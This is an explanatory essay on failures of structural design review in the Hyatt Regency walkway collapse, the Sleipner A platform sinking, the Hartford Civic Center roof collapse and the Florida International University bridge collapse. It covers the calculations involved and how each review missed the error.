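If the engineers had designed the single-rod connection properly, with an ultimate capacity of 33.9 kips, and Havens had then made the same change, the connection would probably have held that night's load of 21.4 kips, although a full design crowd could still have broken it. The collapse that night therefore required two errors, a connection that was too weak and a change that doubled the force on it.

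A reviewer who examined only the change could have rejected it and kept the single rod. That would have saved the people in the lobby, but the hotel would still have had three walkways that did not meet the building code.

### The design and the city's review

The architects hired an engineering firm run by Jack Gillum, called G.C.E. in the court records, to do all the structural work for $247,500. Gillum put his seal on the drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, did the work under his supervision. Duncan had never designed a system like these walkways.

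According to Smith, an engineer who left the design of a connection to the fabricator was supposed to show this in how he drew it. Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design the connection between the beams and the rods. But his drawing looked like a finished design and left out the loads he had noted on his preliminary sketches. Havens assumed the connection had already been designed. It had engineers who could have designed it, but they had no reason to think the job was theirs and lacked the loads they needed to do it.

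The drawing also had an error that didn't depend on any change by Havens. It called for rods of ordinary steel, which the code allowed to carry 21.3 kips each, but the upper rods had to carry 40.7 kips in either scheme. They didn't break in the collapse, but checking one against its design load would have revealed the mistake. Missouri's Administrative Hearing Commission, which heard the licensing case, found that Gillum had sealed the drawing without reviewing it or making sure somebody else had.

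Kansas City's Codes Administration Office also reviewed the plans. Its six pages of handwritten notes on the walkways, from March 1978, deal with how long the steel would withstand a fire. After meeting in April, the office and the architects agreed to enclose the steel in plasterboard. The sheet that showed the connections is dated 12 May, two months after the notes. The city approved the plans, but cities giving this kind of approval normally rely on the engineer's seal as assurance that the structure is strong enough.

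The fire review made the walkways heavier. The board weighed about 2,300 pounds on a typical span and some 18,000 pounds across the two walkways that fell, nearly twice the estimated weight of the people on them. The Bureau's engineers could not tell whether anyone had revised the structure to allow for it, because they had requested the design calculations through the mayor's office, which never obtained them. The finished walkways were also about 8 percent heavier than the drawings implied, partly because workers had added a layer to the decks to level out the sag. These additions were small compared with the shortfall in strength, but the structure had no margin to absorb them.

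### The change and the three stamps

Havens proposed the second set of rods in early 1979. Its representative later testified that the company had telephoned G.C.E. for approval, but G.C.E. denied receiving the call, according to Texas A&M University's *The Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (2017), a teaching case for engineering students. Smith treats it as established that Duncan received the request and approved it. Whether the call took place affects who was to blame, but G.C.E. had other chances to notice the change.

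One of the architects testified that he had asked Duncan whether the double rods were structurally sound, and that Duncan had said they were. The engineers argued on appeal that the conversation had been about appearance, but Smith found it hard to see why an architect would consult a structural engineer about that. Duncan also testified that he had calculated one of the forces in the beam, but the firm's records contained no such calculation. The Commission found that he had not made other calculations that the change required.

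G.C.E. had another chance when it reviewed the shop drawings. According to Texas A&M University, Havens sent a batch of 42 on 16 February, and G.C.E. returned them with its approval stamp ten days later. The drawings that the Bureau examined carried the review stamps of the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect. G.C.E. had contracted to do all the structural engineering, so the contractor and architect could reasonably leave questions of strength to it, and the three stamps amounted to at most one check of strength.

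A technician at G.C.E. did that check by comparing the sizes and materials on the shop drawings with those on the design drawings. He noticed that one rod had become two, and he asked Duncan about that and about the strength of the rods. Both questions concerned real errors. Duncan replied that the new arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept". EJCDC, a committee of American engineering organisations that publishes model contracts, adds that the technician did not know how to analyse the changed connection. He therefore had to rely on Duncan to tell him whether the change mattered.

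Duncan's answer was correct about the forces in the rods but wrong about the connection. STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* suggests that he never realised that the load had increased. The shop drawings may have contributed, because such drawings show parts separately so that workers can make them. A reviewer has to put the parts together, in a sketch or mentally, to see how they pull on each other. By Smith's account, this was standard practice, but Duncan did not do it.

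The firm had a rule requiring a detailed check of special connections, including those whose failure would bring down the rest of the structure. The walkway connections belonged in that category, but they received only the technician's comparison. Inexperience may also have played a part. Texas A&M University dates Duncan's Missouri engineering licence to 27 February 1979, the day after the drawings went back to Havens.

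The change was easy to understand, and the reviewer with the least training noticed it. The review failed because the person who answered his question had designed the connection and already accepted the change, and so was checking their own work.

### After the roof fell

On 14 October 1979, while the hotel was under construction, more than 2,700 square feet of the atrium roof collapsed. Investigators traced the failure to poor workmanship at a roof connection. The collapse was a warning that the rest of the atrium might also have defects, and several people acted on it.

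The owner hired an independent firm, Seiden-Page, to find out why the roof had fallen. Its contract required nothing more, so the only outside engineers on the job had no duty to examine the walkways. In its own investigation, G.C.E. found errors in its design drawings for other parts of the atrium and discrepancies it had missed when reviewing the shop drawings, so the firm now had direct evidence that its checks were letting errors through.

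The owner and architects then paid G.C.E. an additional fee to check the design of the entire atrium. Gillum told the owner's representative that "he would personally look at every connection in the hotel". The construction manager specifically asked for an inspection of the walkways, including their connections, and Duncan later told him it had been done. G.C.E. wrote in its report, "we then checked the suspended bridges and found them to be satisfactory". According to Smith, the engineers had checked only the roof steel.

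This was probably the best of the missed opportunities. The owner had paid for the work, the construction manager had identified the right parts to check, and the engineers knew that their earlier reviews had missed things. But the owner gave the job to the firm whose work was in doubt, and the firm reported a check that it had not carried out. Anyone who asked to see the walkway calculations could have discovered the omission.

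The architect's construction log for 30 October mentions a report that fitters were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by the team inspecting the atrium connections. The log is unclear about what the inspectors said, and they may have been worried about the roof steel above the walkway rather than the walkway itself.

The engineers testified that they had asked three times for a representative on site during construction, and that the owner had declined because of the cost. Someone on site might have caught the bad workmanship in the roof. But the Bureau's engineers found that Havens had built the walkways essentially as its shop drawings showed, so an inspector who compared the steel with the approved drawings would have found that they matched.

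### Who answered for it

In February 1984 Missouri's licensing board for engineers filed a complaint against Duncan, Gillum and G.C.E. The Commission heard evidence for 27 days and issued a 442-page decision in November 1985. It found Duncan grossly negligent for the design drawing and for failing to review the shop drawings, defining gross negligence as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". It also found him guilty of misconduct for assuring the architects that the double rods were safe without having done the work needed to know. It held Gillum responsible for Duncan's failures because the design drawings carried Gillum's seal, and found him grossly negligent in his own right. The board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate.

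The engineers' main defence was that structural engineers customarily relied on fabricators to design steel connections, and that the fault therefore lay with Havens. Gillum testified that he could not accept responsibility for shop drawings prepared by another company's engineers, because he had no authority over those engineers. In *The Engineer of Record and Design Responsibility*, Gillum (2000) wrote as the project's structural engineer of record and described the profession's nineteen years of effort to understand what had happened and who was at fault.

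The defence has some merit, since the custom was real and Havens had capable engineers. But the custom works only if the drawing gives the loads and makes clear that the fabricator is to design the connection, and Duncan's drawing did neither. Gillum's argument about authority is also weaker than it seems, because although he could not direct Havens's staff, his firm could refuse to approve their drawings, and nobody could start work without that approval.

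The appeal court rejected the defence on legal grounds. Under Missouri law, an engineer who seals any of the plans is responsible for the whole engineering project, except for any documents the engineer expressly disclaims. Gillum had disclaimed nothing. Smith wrote that custom could not override the statute and that the engineers could not pass this duty to anyone else. The court upheld the revocations. It reversed one finding against Gillum, about the atrium check that never took place, because the board had not included the matter in the complaint, although the court said the evidence fully supported the finding.

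Engineers disagreed about how serious the misconduct was. ASCE (2007) recounts that its conduct committee recommended expelling the engineer who had sealed the drawings. The society's board decided that he was "vicariously responsible" but not guilty of gross negligence, and suspended him for three years. The state licensing case went further than the board and found that he had personally neglected his duty. Duncan and Gillum later lost their Texas licences too, but continued to practise in other states, according to Texas A&M University.

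### Rules for connections and changes

In October 1985, a month before the Commission's decision, ASCE adopted a policy on responsibility for steel connections. *Who Should Be Responsible for Structural Steel Design?* (1986) explains that the engineer of record is responsible for the integrity of the whole structural design. The engineer must either design the connections or review and approve the fabricator's choices "for structural adequacy". Such a review requires more than the general agreement that an approval stamp usually conveys.

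The policy still lets engineers delegate connection design, but it removes the assumption that made the Hyatt error possible. An engineer who leaves a connection to the fabricator must now check the strength of the fabricator's design. But this was a professional society's policy, not a law, and G.C.E. already had a similar rule. Assigning a check to someone does not ensure that they do it, as the supposed inspection of the walkways in 1979 showed.

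Under New York's peer-review rule, the engineer under review decides whether a change needs a new review. Duncan thought that two rods were basically the same as one, so he would probably not have sent the change to a peer reviewer. A stricter rule could require a new review whenever a change alters the load path, even if the designer considers the change minor. That rule would have covered the Hyatt rods. In the original design, the weight of the second-floor walkway went straight up the rod to the roof, but after the change it had to pass through the fourth-floor beam.

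## Checking a computer analysis: Sleipner A and the Hartford Civic Center

Duncan could have calculated the force on the Hyatt's fourth-floor connection with a sketch and a few lines of arithmetic. For an arena roof or an oil platform, engineers rely on finite element analysis, which produces far more numbers than a reviewer could reproduce by hand. The reviewer can still test the results by building another model, calculating a few forces by hand, or comparing the predictions with how the real structure behaves.

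A second model can expose typing mistakes and faults in the software, especially if the reviewer builds it from the drawings. But it will repeat any assumption the reviewer copies from the designer, and it may have gaps of its own, as the reviewer's model of the Florida International University bridge did. A hand calculation reveals only large errors, but it needs no software and few of the designer's assumptions. Measuring the structure tests the design and the workmanship together, but by then the structure is at least partly built and stopping work is expensive.

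### The Sleipner A platform

Norwegian Contractors had built eleven concrete platforms of the same type for the North Sea before it took on Sleipner A for Statoil, Norway's state oil company. The concrete base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 hollow cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts to support a steel deck. Such a base floats during construction. To fit the deck, a crew lets water into the cells until the base is almost submerged, floats the deck over it, and pumps the water out so that the base rises and lifts the deck.

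During this operation the base sits about 20 metres deeper than it will in service, so its walls face their greatest water pressure. The designers can't make the walls much thicker, because the base might then fail to float or be unstable under tow. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) write in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* that such platforms therefore have rather low safety factors. Collins and Vecchio, of the University of Toronto, studied the failure at the request of the Norwegian firm that designed the structure.

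The cells had curved outer walls and straight walls between them. Where three cells met, the walls enclosed a small triangular space called a tricell. The 32 tricells were open at the top and filled with seawater once the base was deep enough. The shaft beside some of them stayed largely empty, so water pushed on one side of the walls separating them from the shaft with little to resist it on the other. A curved wall can resist pressure as an arch does, by squeezing along its length. A straight wall works more like a beam, and the load tends to slice through it near its ends with a force called shear.

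Early on 23 August 1991, the base was about 5 metres short of its planned depth in a fjord near Stavanger when people on board heard a loud bang. Water poured into the drilling shaft faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank in about 18 minutes. According to Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*, a history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, all 22 people on board escaped unhurt. The cells imploded on the way down, and seismological stations recorded the impact. The base had cost $180 million, and Collins and colleagues put the total loss at about $700 million.

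Only rubble remained, so the investigators had to work out the cause from calculations and tests. Statoil's team considered 24 other explanations before concluding that a tricell wall had failed, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) recounts that Norwegian Contractors commissioned tests on eight full-scale sections, which confirmed the diagnosis. The Toronto engineers built a computer model that accounted for how reinforced concrete cracks. Their first run predicted that the wall would fail under 62 metres of water, close to the estimated 65 metres at which it had failed.

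### How the shear force came out too low

To build a finite element model, an engineer divides the structure into pieces called elements, which together form a mesh. Smaller elements usually give a more accurate answer but take more computing, which was expensive when the team designed Sleipner A in the late 1980s. Their model had 23,000 elements, which is few for such a large and intricate structure.

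The mesh was coarsest where accuracy mattered most. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) reconstructs the design from internal reports and interviews with the engineers. When the team found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness, they filled in the sharp corners of the tricells instead of thickening the walls. This shortened the walls but also cut the number of elements along each one from six to four. The engineers thought this would not affect the accuracy of the analysis. Some of the remaining elements were also skewed, with corners 13 or 26 degrees away from a right angle.

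Shear in an evenly loaded wall is zero at the middle and increases linearly to a maximum at each end. The analysis gave one stress for each element, so the engineers had to extrapolate to find the force at the end. *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform* (Barry, 2013) reports that they fitted a parabola instead of a straight line. It is an undergraduate paper and weak evidence for what the engineers did, but its account of the mechanics is correct.

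NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from an international association for engineering simulation, shows how much the shape of the elements affects the computed shear. On a simplified tricell with rectangular elements, extending a straight line through two values to the wall's end gave exactly the right shear there. With skewed elements like Sleipner's, the shear was about 48 percent wrong even at the point where the software calculated it. An engineer who took that value as the maximum would have been wrong by 62 percent.

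Statoil's inquiry found that the real analysis underestimated the shear forces by 47 percent. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute that investigated the loss, reported the same figure, while Wackers gives 43 percent.

Because the calculated shear force was too low, the tricell walls were designed with too little steel. Stirrups are bars that tie the two faces of a wall together and keep a shear crack from opening. In the tricell walls, they stopped just below the place that failed. A straight bar about a metre long, with a plate at each end, crossed the corner there, but it was too short to make up for the missing stirrups. Collins and colleagues calculated that the wall could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued upwards or the bar had been half a metre longer.

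The straight bar was a substitute. The first drawings showed a bar bent like a bicycle handlebar, which the company had used since tricell corners cracked on an earlier platform. Norwegian Contractors then asked to use straight bars, which were easier to place and left over in its stock. The engineering firm checked them and agreed.

### The hand check

A reviewer could have found the correct shear force without a computer. The water pushes evenly on a wall that has the same support at both ends, so each end must carry half the load:

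shear at each end = water pressure × half the span of the wall.

This follows from the balance of forces and doesn't depend on the stiffness of the concrete or the choice of mesh. The NAFEMS exercise uses a span of 5 metres, which approximates the real wall. Water pressure increases by about 10 kilonewtons per square metre for every metre of depth, so under the 70 metres planned for fitting the deck it is about 700. For a strip of wall one metre high, the shear at each end is therefore

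700 × 2.5 = 1,750 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 175 tonnes.

The computer analysis would have given about 930, or 53 percent of the correct value. The reviewer would not have needed the exact span to see that something was wrong, because a force that low would be correct only for a wall about half as wide.

The computer output could have provided the same check. Finite element software calculates forces at the corners of each element as well as the stresses inside it, and the corner forces balance the applied load however coarse the mesh is. NAFEMS found that adding up these forces gave the correct shear even on its crudest model.

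Correcting the force might still not have saved the platform, because the designers also overestimated the wall's strength. They used a formula from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code that overstated how much compression along a wall helps it resist shear.

| Depth of water | Metres |
|---|---|
| Planned depth for fitting the deck | 70 |
| Depth the wall should withstand, with a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 |
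| Failure depth according to the code formula | 120 |
| Failure depth according to the Toronto analysis | 62 |
| Estimated depth at the actual failure | 65 |

The 120-metre figure appears to be based on the correct shear force. If so, a reviewer who corrected the force and then applied the code formula would have passed the wall. Statoil's team also found that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the corner joint needed its own detailed analysis. The hand check would have shown that the computer analysis was badly wrong at the ends of the tricell walls. Someone would then have had to ask why, and examine those walls closely enough to doubt the formula too.

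### Why the reviews missed it

The designers used the software to examine several thousand places under several hundred load cases, then checked by hand the places it flagged as critical. Because the calculated force was too low and the calculated strength too high, the software did not flag the ends of the tricell walls, so they did not get the hand check, the one check that might have exposed the error.

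The numbers also looked precise. The designers specified curved outer walls 490 millimetres thick instead of 500, a reduction of 2 percent, based on an analysis that was wrong by nearly half elsewhere in the structure.

Veritec, a verification company under contract to Statoil, did warn that irregular elements might make the results inaccurate, although it was mainly concerned with long, narrow ones. Norwegian Contractors had two consultants go through all the skewed elements in the model. The consultants recommended changes in several places, including the domes on top of the cells, but the team left the tricells alone. A handbook said that elements skewed by up to 45 degrees generally gave good results, and an earlier platform had used similar elements in its domes.

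These were reasonable grounds for thinking that such elements were usually acceptable, but they did not show that the computed force in this wall was correct. Comparing one computed force with the load on the wall would have addressed Veritec's concern more directly than the handbook could.

Other arrangements made the error harder to see. Statoil wanted to spend fewer hours on review than it had on earlier platforms, and Veritec examined only the documents that Statoil selected. Most of the results went to the engineering firm only as data files, not in the printed report. To save on drawings, that firm drew each tricell with all the steel it had at any level. A separate list gave the number of bars at each height, which could be zero. A reviewer could therefore see steel in the drawing without noticing that some of it was absent higher up.

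Wackers concludes from this history that there was no error. The team broke no rule, its choices seemed sensible at the time, and the design passed every formal check. In his view, investigators created the "error" afterwards because they knew the outcome. Wackers is right that hindsight makes the problem look easier. A professor told him that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results were wrong, but the student would first have had to choose to check this wall out of thousands of places.

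But the team had a reason to choose it. Tricell corners had cracked on the Statfjord A platform in the 1970s, and the company had changed its designs in response. The computed force was wrong by nearly half before the base entered deep water, whether or not any rule forbade the elements used to compute it. Wackers explains well why competent people accepted the number, but the explanation does not show that the number was correct.

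### The Hartford roof

The main problem at the Hartford Civic Center, an arena in Connecticut, was that the engineers had left some of the structure, and a way it could fail, out of their model. A hand calculation of the total load would not have revealed this.

The Hartford roof measured 300 by 360 feet and rested on four pylons, 83 feet above the floor. To save money, the engineers proposed a space frame, a three-dimensional lattice of steel bars. Its upper and lower grids were 21 feet apart, with diagonal bars between them. Because the design was unusual, the engineers used computer analysis to verify that it was safe.

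At 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, during the heaviest snowstorm since the Hartford Civic Center opened, the middle of the arena's roof fell to the floor. About five thousand basketball fans had left a few hours earlier, and nobody was hurt.

The city's investigators, Lev Zetlin Associates, found that the roof collapsed under 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, about half the 140 it should have been able to carry. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) describes their findings in some detail. The frame was heavier than the engineers had estimated, at 23 pounds per square foot instead of 18, but the larger problem was the bars in the upper grid.

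Those bars were in compression. A long, thin bar in compression can buckle, or bow sideways, under a load much too small to crush the steel. Doubling the length between supports cuts the buckling load to a quarter, by the standard formula for slender bars. The upper bars were 30 feet long, so their strength depended heavily on whether something held them in place at the middle.

The designers assumed that braces held each bar at its middle, which would have made it behave like two 15-foot bars. The bars along the edges of the roof had no effective brace there. Most of the interior bars had braces, but these lay in a single plane, so the bars could still bow at right angles to it. Many of the diagonals also met the frame some distance below the upper bars instead of at the same point. The connection between them could flex, so it acted as a spring where the designers had assumed a rigid support.

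Lev Zetlin Associates calculated that the bars along the east and west edges were overloaded by 852 percent, or about nine and a half times the permitted force. The overload was 213 percent for the bars along the north and south edges and 72 percent for the interior bars running east to west. Bars overloaded by 852 percent would start to bow almost at once. The investigators concluded that the roof began to fail as soon as it was complete, and a photograph taken during construction shows two bowed bars. The roof presumably stood for five years because neighbouring bars took over some of the load.

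The engineers could not have learned this from their computer model. They included only the bars of the two grids and the main diagonals, and applied the roof's weight only at the main joints. They left out the intermediate bars that were supposed to provide the bracing, and the posts that bent some edge bars by pressing on the middle of them. ASCE, too, attributes the missed weaknesses to this simplified model.

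A reviewer who ran the same model through different software would have got the same reassuring answer. To find the flaw, the reviewer would have had to compare the model with the drawings of the joints and check what stopped each compressed bar from moving sideways, in both directions.

Investigators disagreed about how the bars failed. Each bar consisted of four steel angles arranged in a cross, a shape that is easy to connect but twists easily. In a separate investigation, Loomis, Loomis and colleagues concluded that the bars had twisted before they could bow. They calculated that 12 to 15 pounds of snow per square foot would bring down the roof, and 14 to 19 had fallen. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a faulty weld at the scoreboard, and the design engineers disputed the Lev Zetlin report. The parties settled out of court, so no judge ruled on the cause. But the investigators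 in both main inquiries blamed gross design errors, and in both accounts the bars failed in a way that the engineers had assumed they could ignore.

Hartford usually required a peer review for projects of this size but did not require one for the Civic Center. Lev Zetlin Associates thought a second opinion would probably have revealed the flaws. That seems likely if the reviewer had studied the joints, but much less likely if the reviewer had only gone through the computer output.

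### Twice the predicted sag

The Hartford engineers had another chance to find their error, because the roof did not move as they had predicted. They had calculated that the middle would move down 13 inches and the corners would move up 6 inches. Workers assembled the frame on the ground, and while it was still there, the inspection agency told the engineers that some joints had moved too much. After hydraulic jacks lifted the frame onto the pylons, but before the roof deck went on, someone measured the sag and found that it was twice the prediction. The engineers replied that differences between theory and reality were to be expected.

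Martin and Delatte take the factor of two from a 1992 book by Levy and Salvadori, whereas Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center*, a web page on the failure, traces it to the Lev Zetlin report and puts it at "as much as double". Neither source gives the measured sag in inches, so the figure is best treated as approximate.

Even so, the engineers could have tested their explanation with simple arithmetic. A frame's sag depends on the weight it carries and its stiffness. The frame was about 28 percent heavier than estimated (23 / 18 = 1.28). If the prediction was for the frame alone, the extra weight explains a sag of 1.28 times the predicted amount. To sag twice as far as predicted, the frame must also have moved about 1.6 times as far under a given load as the model implied. If the 13 inches included the weight of the finished roof, the discrepancy was even larger, because the deck was not yet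 in place.

The engineers did not know the true weight at the time, though they could have worked it out from the pressure in the jacks. They would then have seen that the frame was much more flexible than their model, which was a reason to check the bars and joints. Bowed bars shorten and let a frame sag, so the extra flexibility was a symptom of the actual fault.

The subcontractor attaching panels around the edge later found that they did not fit because the frame had moved so much. The project manager told him to deal with it or be responsible for the delay, so he cut some of the supports and remade others. In 1974, after the arena opened, a member of the public worried about the visible sag, and the engineers and contractor assured the city that the roof was safe. The architect had recommended hiring a structural engineer to oversee construction, but the construction manager refused,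 calling it a waste of money.

The engineers were right that real structures never match a calculation exactly. But without a set limit, engineers can use that argument to excuse a difference of any size. If they had decided before the lift to stop work if the sag was more than, say, 25 percent above the prediction, they would have had to recheck the design after measuring it.

### Knowing what answer to expect

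A reviewer can recognise an implausible result only by comparing it with an expected one. At Hartford the engineers had an expected sag but no limit on how far the actual sag could differ from it. On Sleipner A, the designers apparently had no independent figure for the shear at the end of a tricell wall, so they could not see that the computed value of 930 should have been 1,750.

Reviewers get such figures from experience with familiar structures, though two reviewers may expect different ones. Suppose a designer submits a truss, a frame of straight bars, that weighs 20 tons. A reviewer who would have used 25 tons of steel might accept it without comment, while one who would have used 50 would ask why it was so light. The difference might be harmless, because two safe trusses can differ in weight.

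An estimate is also more useful if the engineer makes it before seeing the computer's answer, since it is easy to find reasons for a number one has already seen. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, a 1997 conference paper, calls for closer links between the preliminary design and the finite element analysis. An engineer who has sized the main walls by hand already has a set of forces to compare with the computer's. Collins and colleagues recommend simple hand calculations for every structure, however complex, to check the software and to help engineers understand which parts matter most.

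Sleipner's owners adopted this order of work for the replacement platform, mainly because lost gas production was worth perhaps $1 million a day and finding and correcting every flaw in the computer routines would have taken too long. The engineers went back to the slide-rule methods of twenty years earlier. By the time the new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole base by hand and workers had built most of it. The new base, with far more reinforcement than the first, took the weight of its deck in April 1993.

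## Commissioning an independent review: the Florida International University bridge

Even a reviewer as careful as the Sleipner engineers became can miss an error in a part of the structure that the review leaves out. Whoever orders an outside review must first decide who will choose and pay the reviewer, since a reviewer who depends on the designer for work has a reason not to object. The contract must then set out what the reviewer will check. This should include the stages of construction, because a half-built structure may carry its loads differently from the finished one. The reviewer also needs enough time, the designer's calculations, and any later information from the site. Someone must have the power to stop the work if the reviewer objects or has not completed the agreed checks.

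The people in charge of a footbridge at Florida International University in Miami got all of these decisions wrong. The bridge fell onto a busy road on 15 March 2018 and killed six people.

### One row of supports

The university hired a contractor, MCM, to design and build the bridge, and MCM hired FIGG Bridge Engineers to design it. The Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) passed along the federal money and supervised the project. The university had no licensed engineers on its staff, so it relied on the firms.

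The main span was 174 feet long. It had a concrete walkway at the bottom and a concrete canopy at the top. A single row of sloping and upright concrete members down the middle joined the two into a truss. Truss bridges traditionally have two rows, one along each side. With only one row, the failure of any member or joint would bring down the span.

Workers cast the main span beside the road, and on 10 March transporters carried it onto its piers. The builders planned to add a second span and a tall pylon later. Five days after the move, the main span fell on vehicles waiting at a red light, killing one worker and five people in the vehicles.

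The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the collapse to a joint at the north end. In *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida* (2019), it found that FIGG had underestimated the force on this joint and overestimated its strength, and that the outside reviewer had caught neither error. The concrete and steel in the debris met the specification, and the builders had followed the drawings closely.

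### How the joint could slide

At the north end, a sloping member, number 11, and an upright, number 12, met the deck at a joint called a node. Member 11 leaned at about 32 degrees and carried weight from the span down towards the pier. Like a ladder leaning against a wall, it pressed down at its foot and also pushed outwards, in this case along the deck towards the end of the bridge.

The deck had already hardened when workers cast the members on top of it, which left a seam between the old concrete and the new. A force that tries to slide one piece of concrete over another along such a seam is called interface shear. Friction resists it, and so do steel bars that cross the seam. Friction increases with the force pressing the two surfaces together, just as a heavy box is harder to push across a floor than a light one. Leaving out any natural bond between the surfaces, as FIGG did, the American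 bridge code gives

capacity = 0.9 × (strength of the steel bars + friction factor × clamping force).

The steel term also carries the friction factor, but FIGG took this factor as 1, the value for a surface that workers have deliberately roughened. The bars had a combined strength of 288 kips, and FIGG put the clamping force at 1,233 kips:

0.9 × (288 + 1,233) = 1,369 kips.

FIGG put the sliding force at 978 kips, so the joint seemed to have plenty of strength to spare.

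### Two forces for the same joint

FIGG had several figures for the sliding force because it had built four computer models. One represented the main span on the transporters, another the span alone on its piers, and two the finished bridge. Of the two models of the finished bridge, the two-dimensional one gave 1,990 kips at the north joint and the three-dimensional one gave less than half of that. FIGG used the lower figure. It designed every joint from its two three-dimensional models and did not compare their results with those of the other two.

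The NTSB could not find the exact source of the error in the lower forces, because FIGG's calculations did not contain enough detail. Nor could it determine why FIGG disregarded the higher ones. The designers may have thought that the full 1,990 kips would never act on the seam, because in the finished bridge the pylon and the second span would have stood behind the joint and taken much of the push. But the main span had to stand without them during construction, and it collapsed at that stage.

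To check the forces, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration each modelled the span as it stood at the time of the collapse, using four different software packages. Their results for the north joint ranged from 1,806 to 1,846 kips.

A reviewer could have found the discrepancy without a computer. The clamping force and the sliding force are the downward and sideways parts of the same push from member 11. At the angle shown on the plans, the sideways part is 1.614 times the downward part. If member 11 pressed down with 1,233 kips, as FIGG assumed when it calculated the joint's capacity, it must also have pushed sideways with

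1,233 × 1.614 = 1,990 kips.

FIGG had taken the clamping force from the model that gave large forces and nearly all of the sliding force from a model that gave small ones. It therefore counted on a hard push from member 11 to clamp the joint, but designed the joint to resist sliding under a push half as hard.

FIGG also overestimated the clamping force. It multiplied the structure's weight by a safety factor of 1.25, which makes a design safer where the weight adds to the load a part must resist. But weight that clamps a joint strengthens it, so the same factor can make the joint seem stronger than it is. The code provides a lower factor of 0.9 for such cases. The rule that let engineers subtract only three-quarters of the gravity force at the Citicorp Center guarded against the same mistake. FIGG also included the weight of pedestrians in the clamping force, although the code allows only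 permanent forces here.

The federal engineers used a factor of 1.0 in their check because the code does not expressly require 0.9 for this calculation. This favored FIGG, but the joint still failed by a wide margin.

| North joint (kips) | FIGG's design | Official recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping force | 1,233 | 967 |
| Capacity | 1,369 | 1,130 |
| Sliding force (demand) | 978 | 1,806 to 1,846 |
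| Demand divided by capacity | 0.71 | 1.60 to 1.63 |

FIGG's error in the sliding force mattered more than its error in the capacity. Correcting only the capacity gives a ratio of sliding force to capacity of 0.87, and the joint passes, while correcting only the sliding force gives a ratio of at least 1.32, and the joint fails. The NTSB estimated that the joint needed about 13 square inches of steel across the seam in addition to the 4.8 that FIGG had provided.

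These forces include safety factors and the weight of a crowd of pedestrians, so a ratio of 1.6 measures how far the joint fell short of the code, not how overloaded it was that day. The formula also leaves out some sources of strength. The south-end joint, for example, had a ratio above 2 but did not fail, because a thicker block of concrete surrounded it.

Another fault in FIGG's drawings was that they did not require the builders to roughen the seam, although the friction factor depended on that roughness. The NTSB concluded that the joint would have been too weak even with a rough surface.

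### What $61,000 bought

Florida required an independent review of unusual bridges like this one, by an approved firm with no other part in the project. The reviewer had to verify the design with different software, not just read through the designer's calculations. The university stated the requirement in its 2014 request for proposals and made the contractor's side responsible for hiring and paying the reviewer. But FIGG and MCM planned to use another of FIGG's offices and did not budget for an outside firm. In June 2016 FDOT told FIGG that it needed an outside firm.

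FIGG then asked for bids. Louis Berger, a large engineering company, bid $110,000, and two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. On 10 August Louis Berger wrote that its price covered "a very thorough scope", warned that a lower fee might buy less effort, and asked for a chance to make a final offer. The next day FIGG wrote that the scope was unchanged and the fee was now $61,000. Louis Berger agreed the same day, cutting its price by 45 percent to $2,000 below the lowest competing bid. It also cut the review time from ten weeks to seven to suit FIGG's schedule.

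FIGG, the designer, had chosen its own checker, negotiated the price and set the deadline. MCM paid Louis Berger, but this did not make Louis Berger independent of FIGG. The schedule allowed two weeks after the go-ahead to calculate the forces. Louis Berger signed its first certificate, for the foundations, on 13 September, three days before the date of its contract.

Its engineer did build a separate finite element model in a different program. The model represented the finished bridge as a single structure and gave the forces in its members. He did not check the nodes or model the stages of construction.

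Either check alone might have missed the fault. A model of the main span by itself would have shown a large force in member 11, but not whether the foot of the member would slide. If the reviewer had checked the node only in the finished bridge, they might have assumed that the pylon and second span would hold it in place. The reviewer needed to check the node at the stage before the pylon and second span were built.

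FDOT's manual called for an interim certificate with the plans at 90 percent completion, but FDOT let FIGG submit those plans for the main structure without the review documents. On 10 February 2017 Louis Berger's engineer signed and sealed the final certificate. It stated that the plans had "been verified by independent review" and complied with state and federal requirements, but did not mention that nobody had checked the nodes.

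### Who limited the review

After the collapse, the engineer told investigators he had initially suggested analysing the connections, but FIGG had not agreed to the money and time this would take. He said analysing the construction stages was never part of the job and would have taken much longer.

The NTSB did not accept this account. Louis Berger's original scope had included the connections, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had revised it. The applicable state and national rules also required a check of the construction stages. According to the trade magazine ENR, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg called the explanation about money "disingenuous and unconscionable".

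FIGG claimed that Louis Berger had "completely failed in their role" without FIGG's knowledge. ENR asked in an editorial why none of this had come up during the project, and noted that the contract did not specify a review of the twisting loads during the move. The state's manual called for a thorough verification of the design but did not expressly mention nodes, and the NTSB thought that an explicit requirement to check them might have prevented the collapse.

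The certification letter matters more than the dispute about scope. A firm may agree to a narrow review for a low fee, as long as everyone who relies on the result knows what it covers. If the letter had said that the engineer had checked the members but not the joints, FDOT could have refused it and FIGG could not have claimed ignorance. FIGG was also partly to blame, because it had a written warning that a lower fee might mean less work, and it cut the fee and the time while asking for the same scope.

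Louis Berger was also not qualified for the job. FDOT required at least three licensed engineers with five years' experience designing complex concrete bridges. FDOT had turned down the company's application in 2013, but its website listed the company as approved because of a clerical error. Louis Berger sent FIGG a printout of the page. FIGG did not ask for the official letter of approval, and FDOT did not check its files when the signed certificates arrived.

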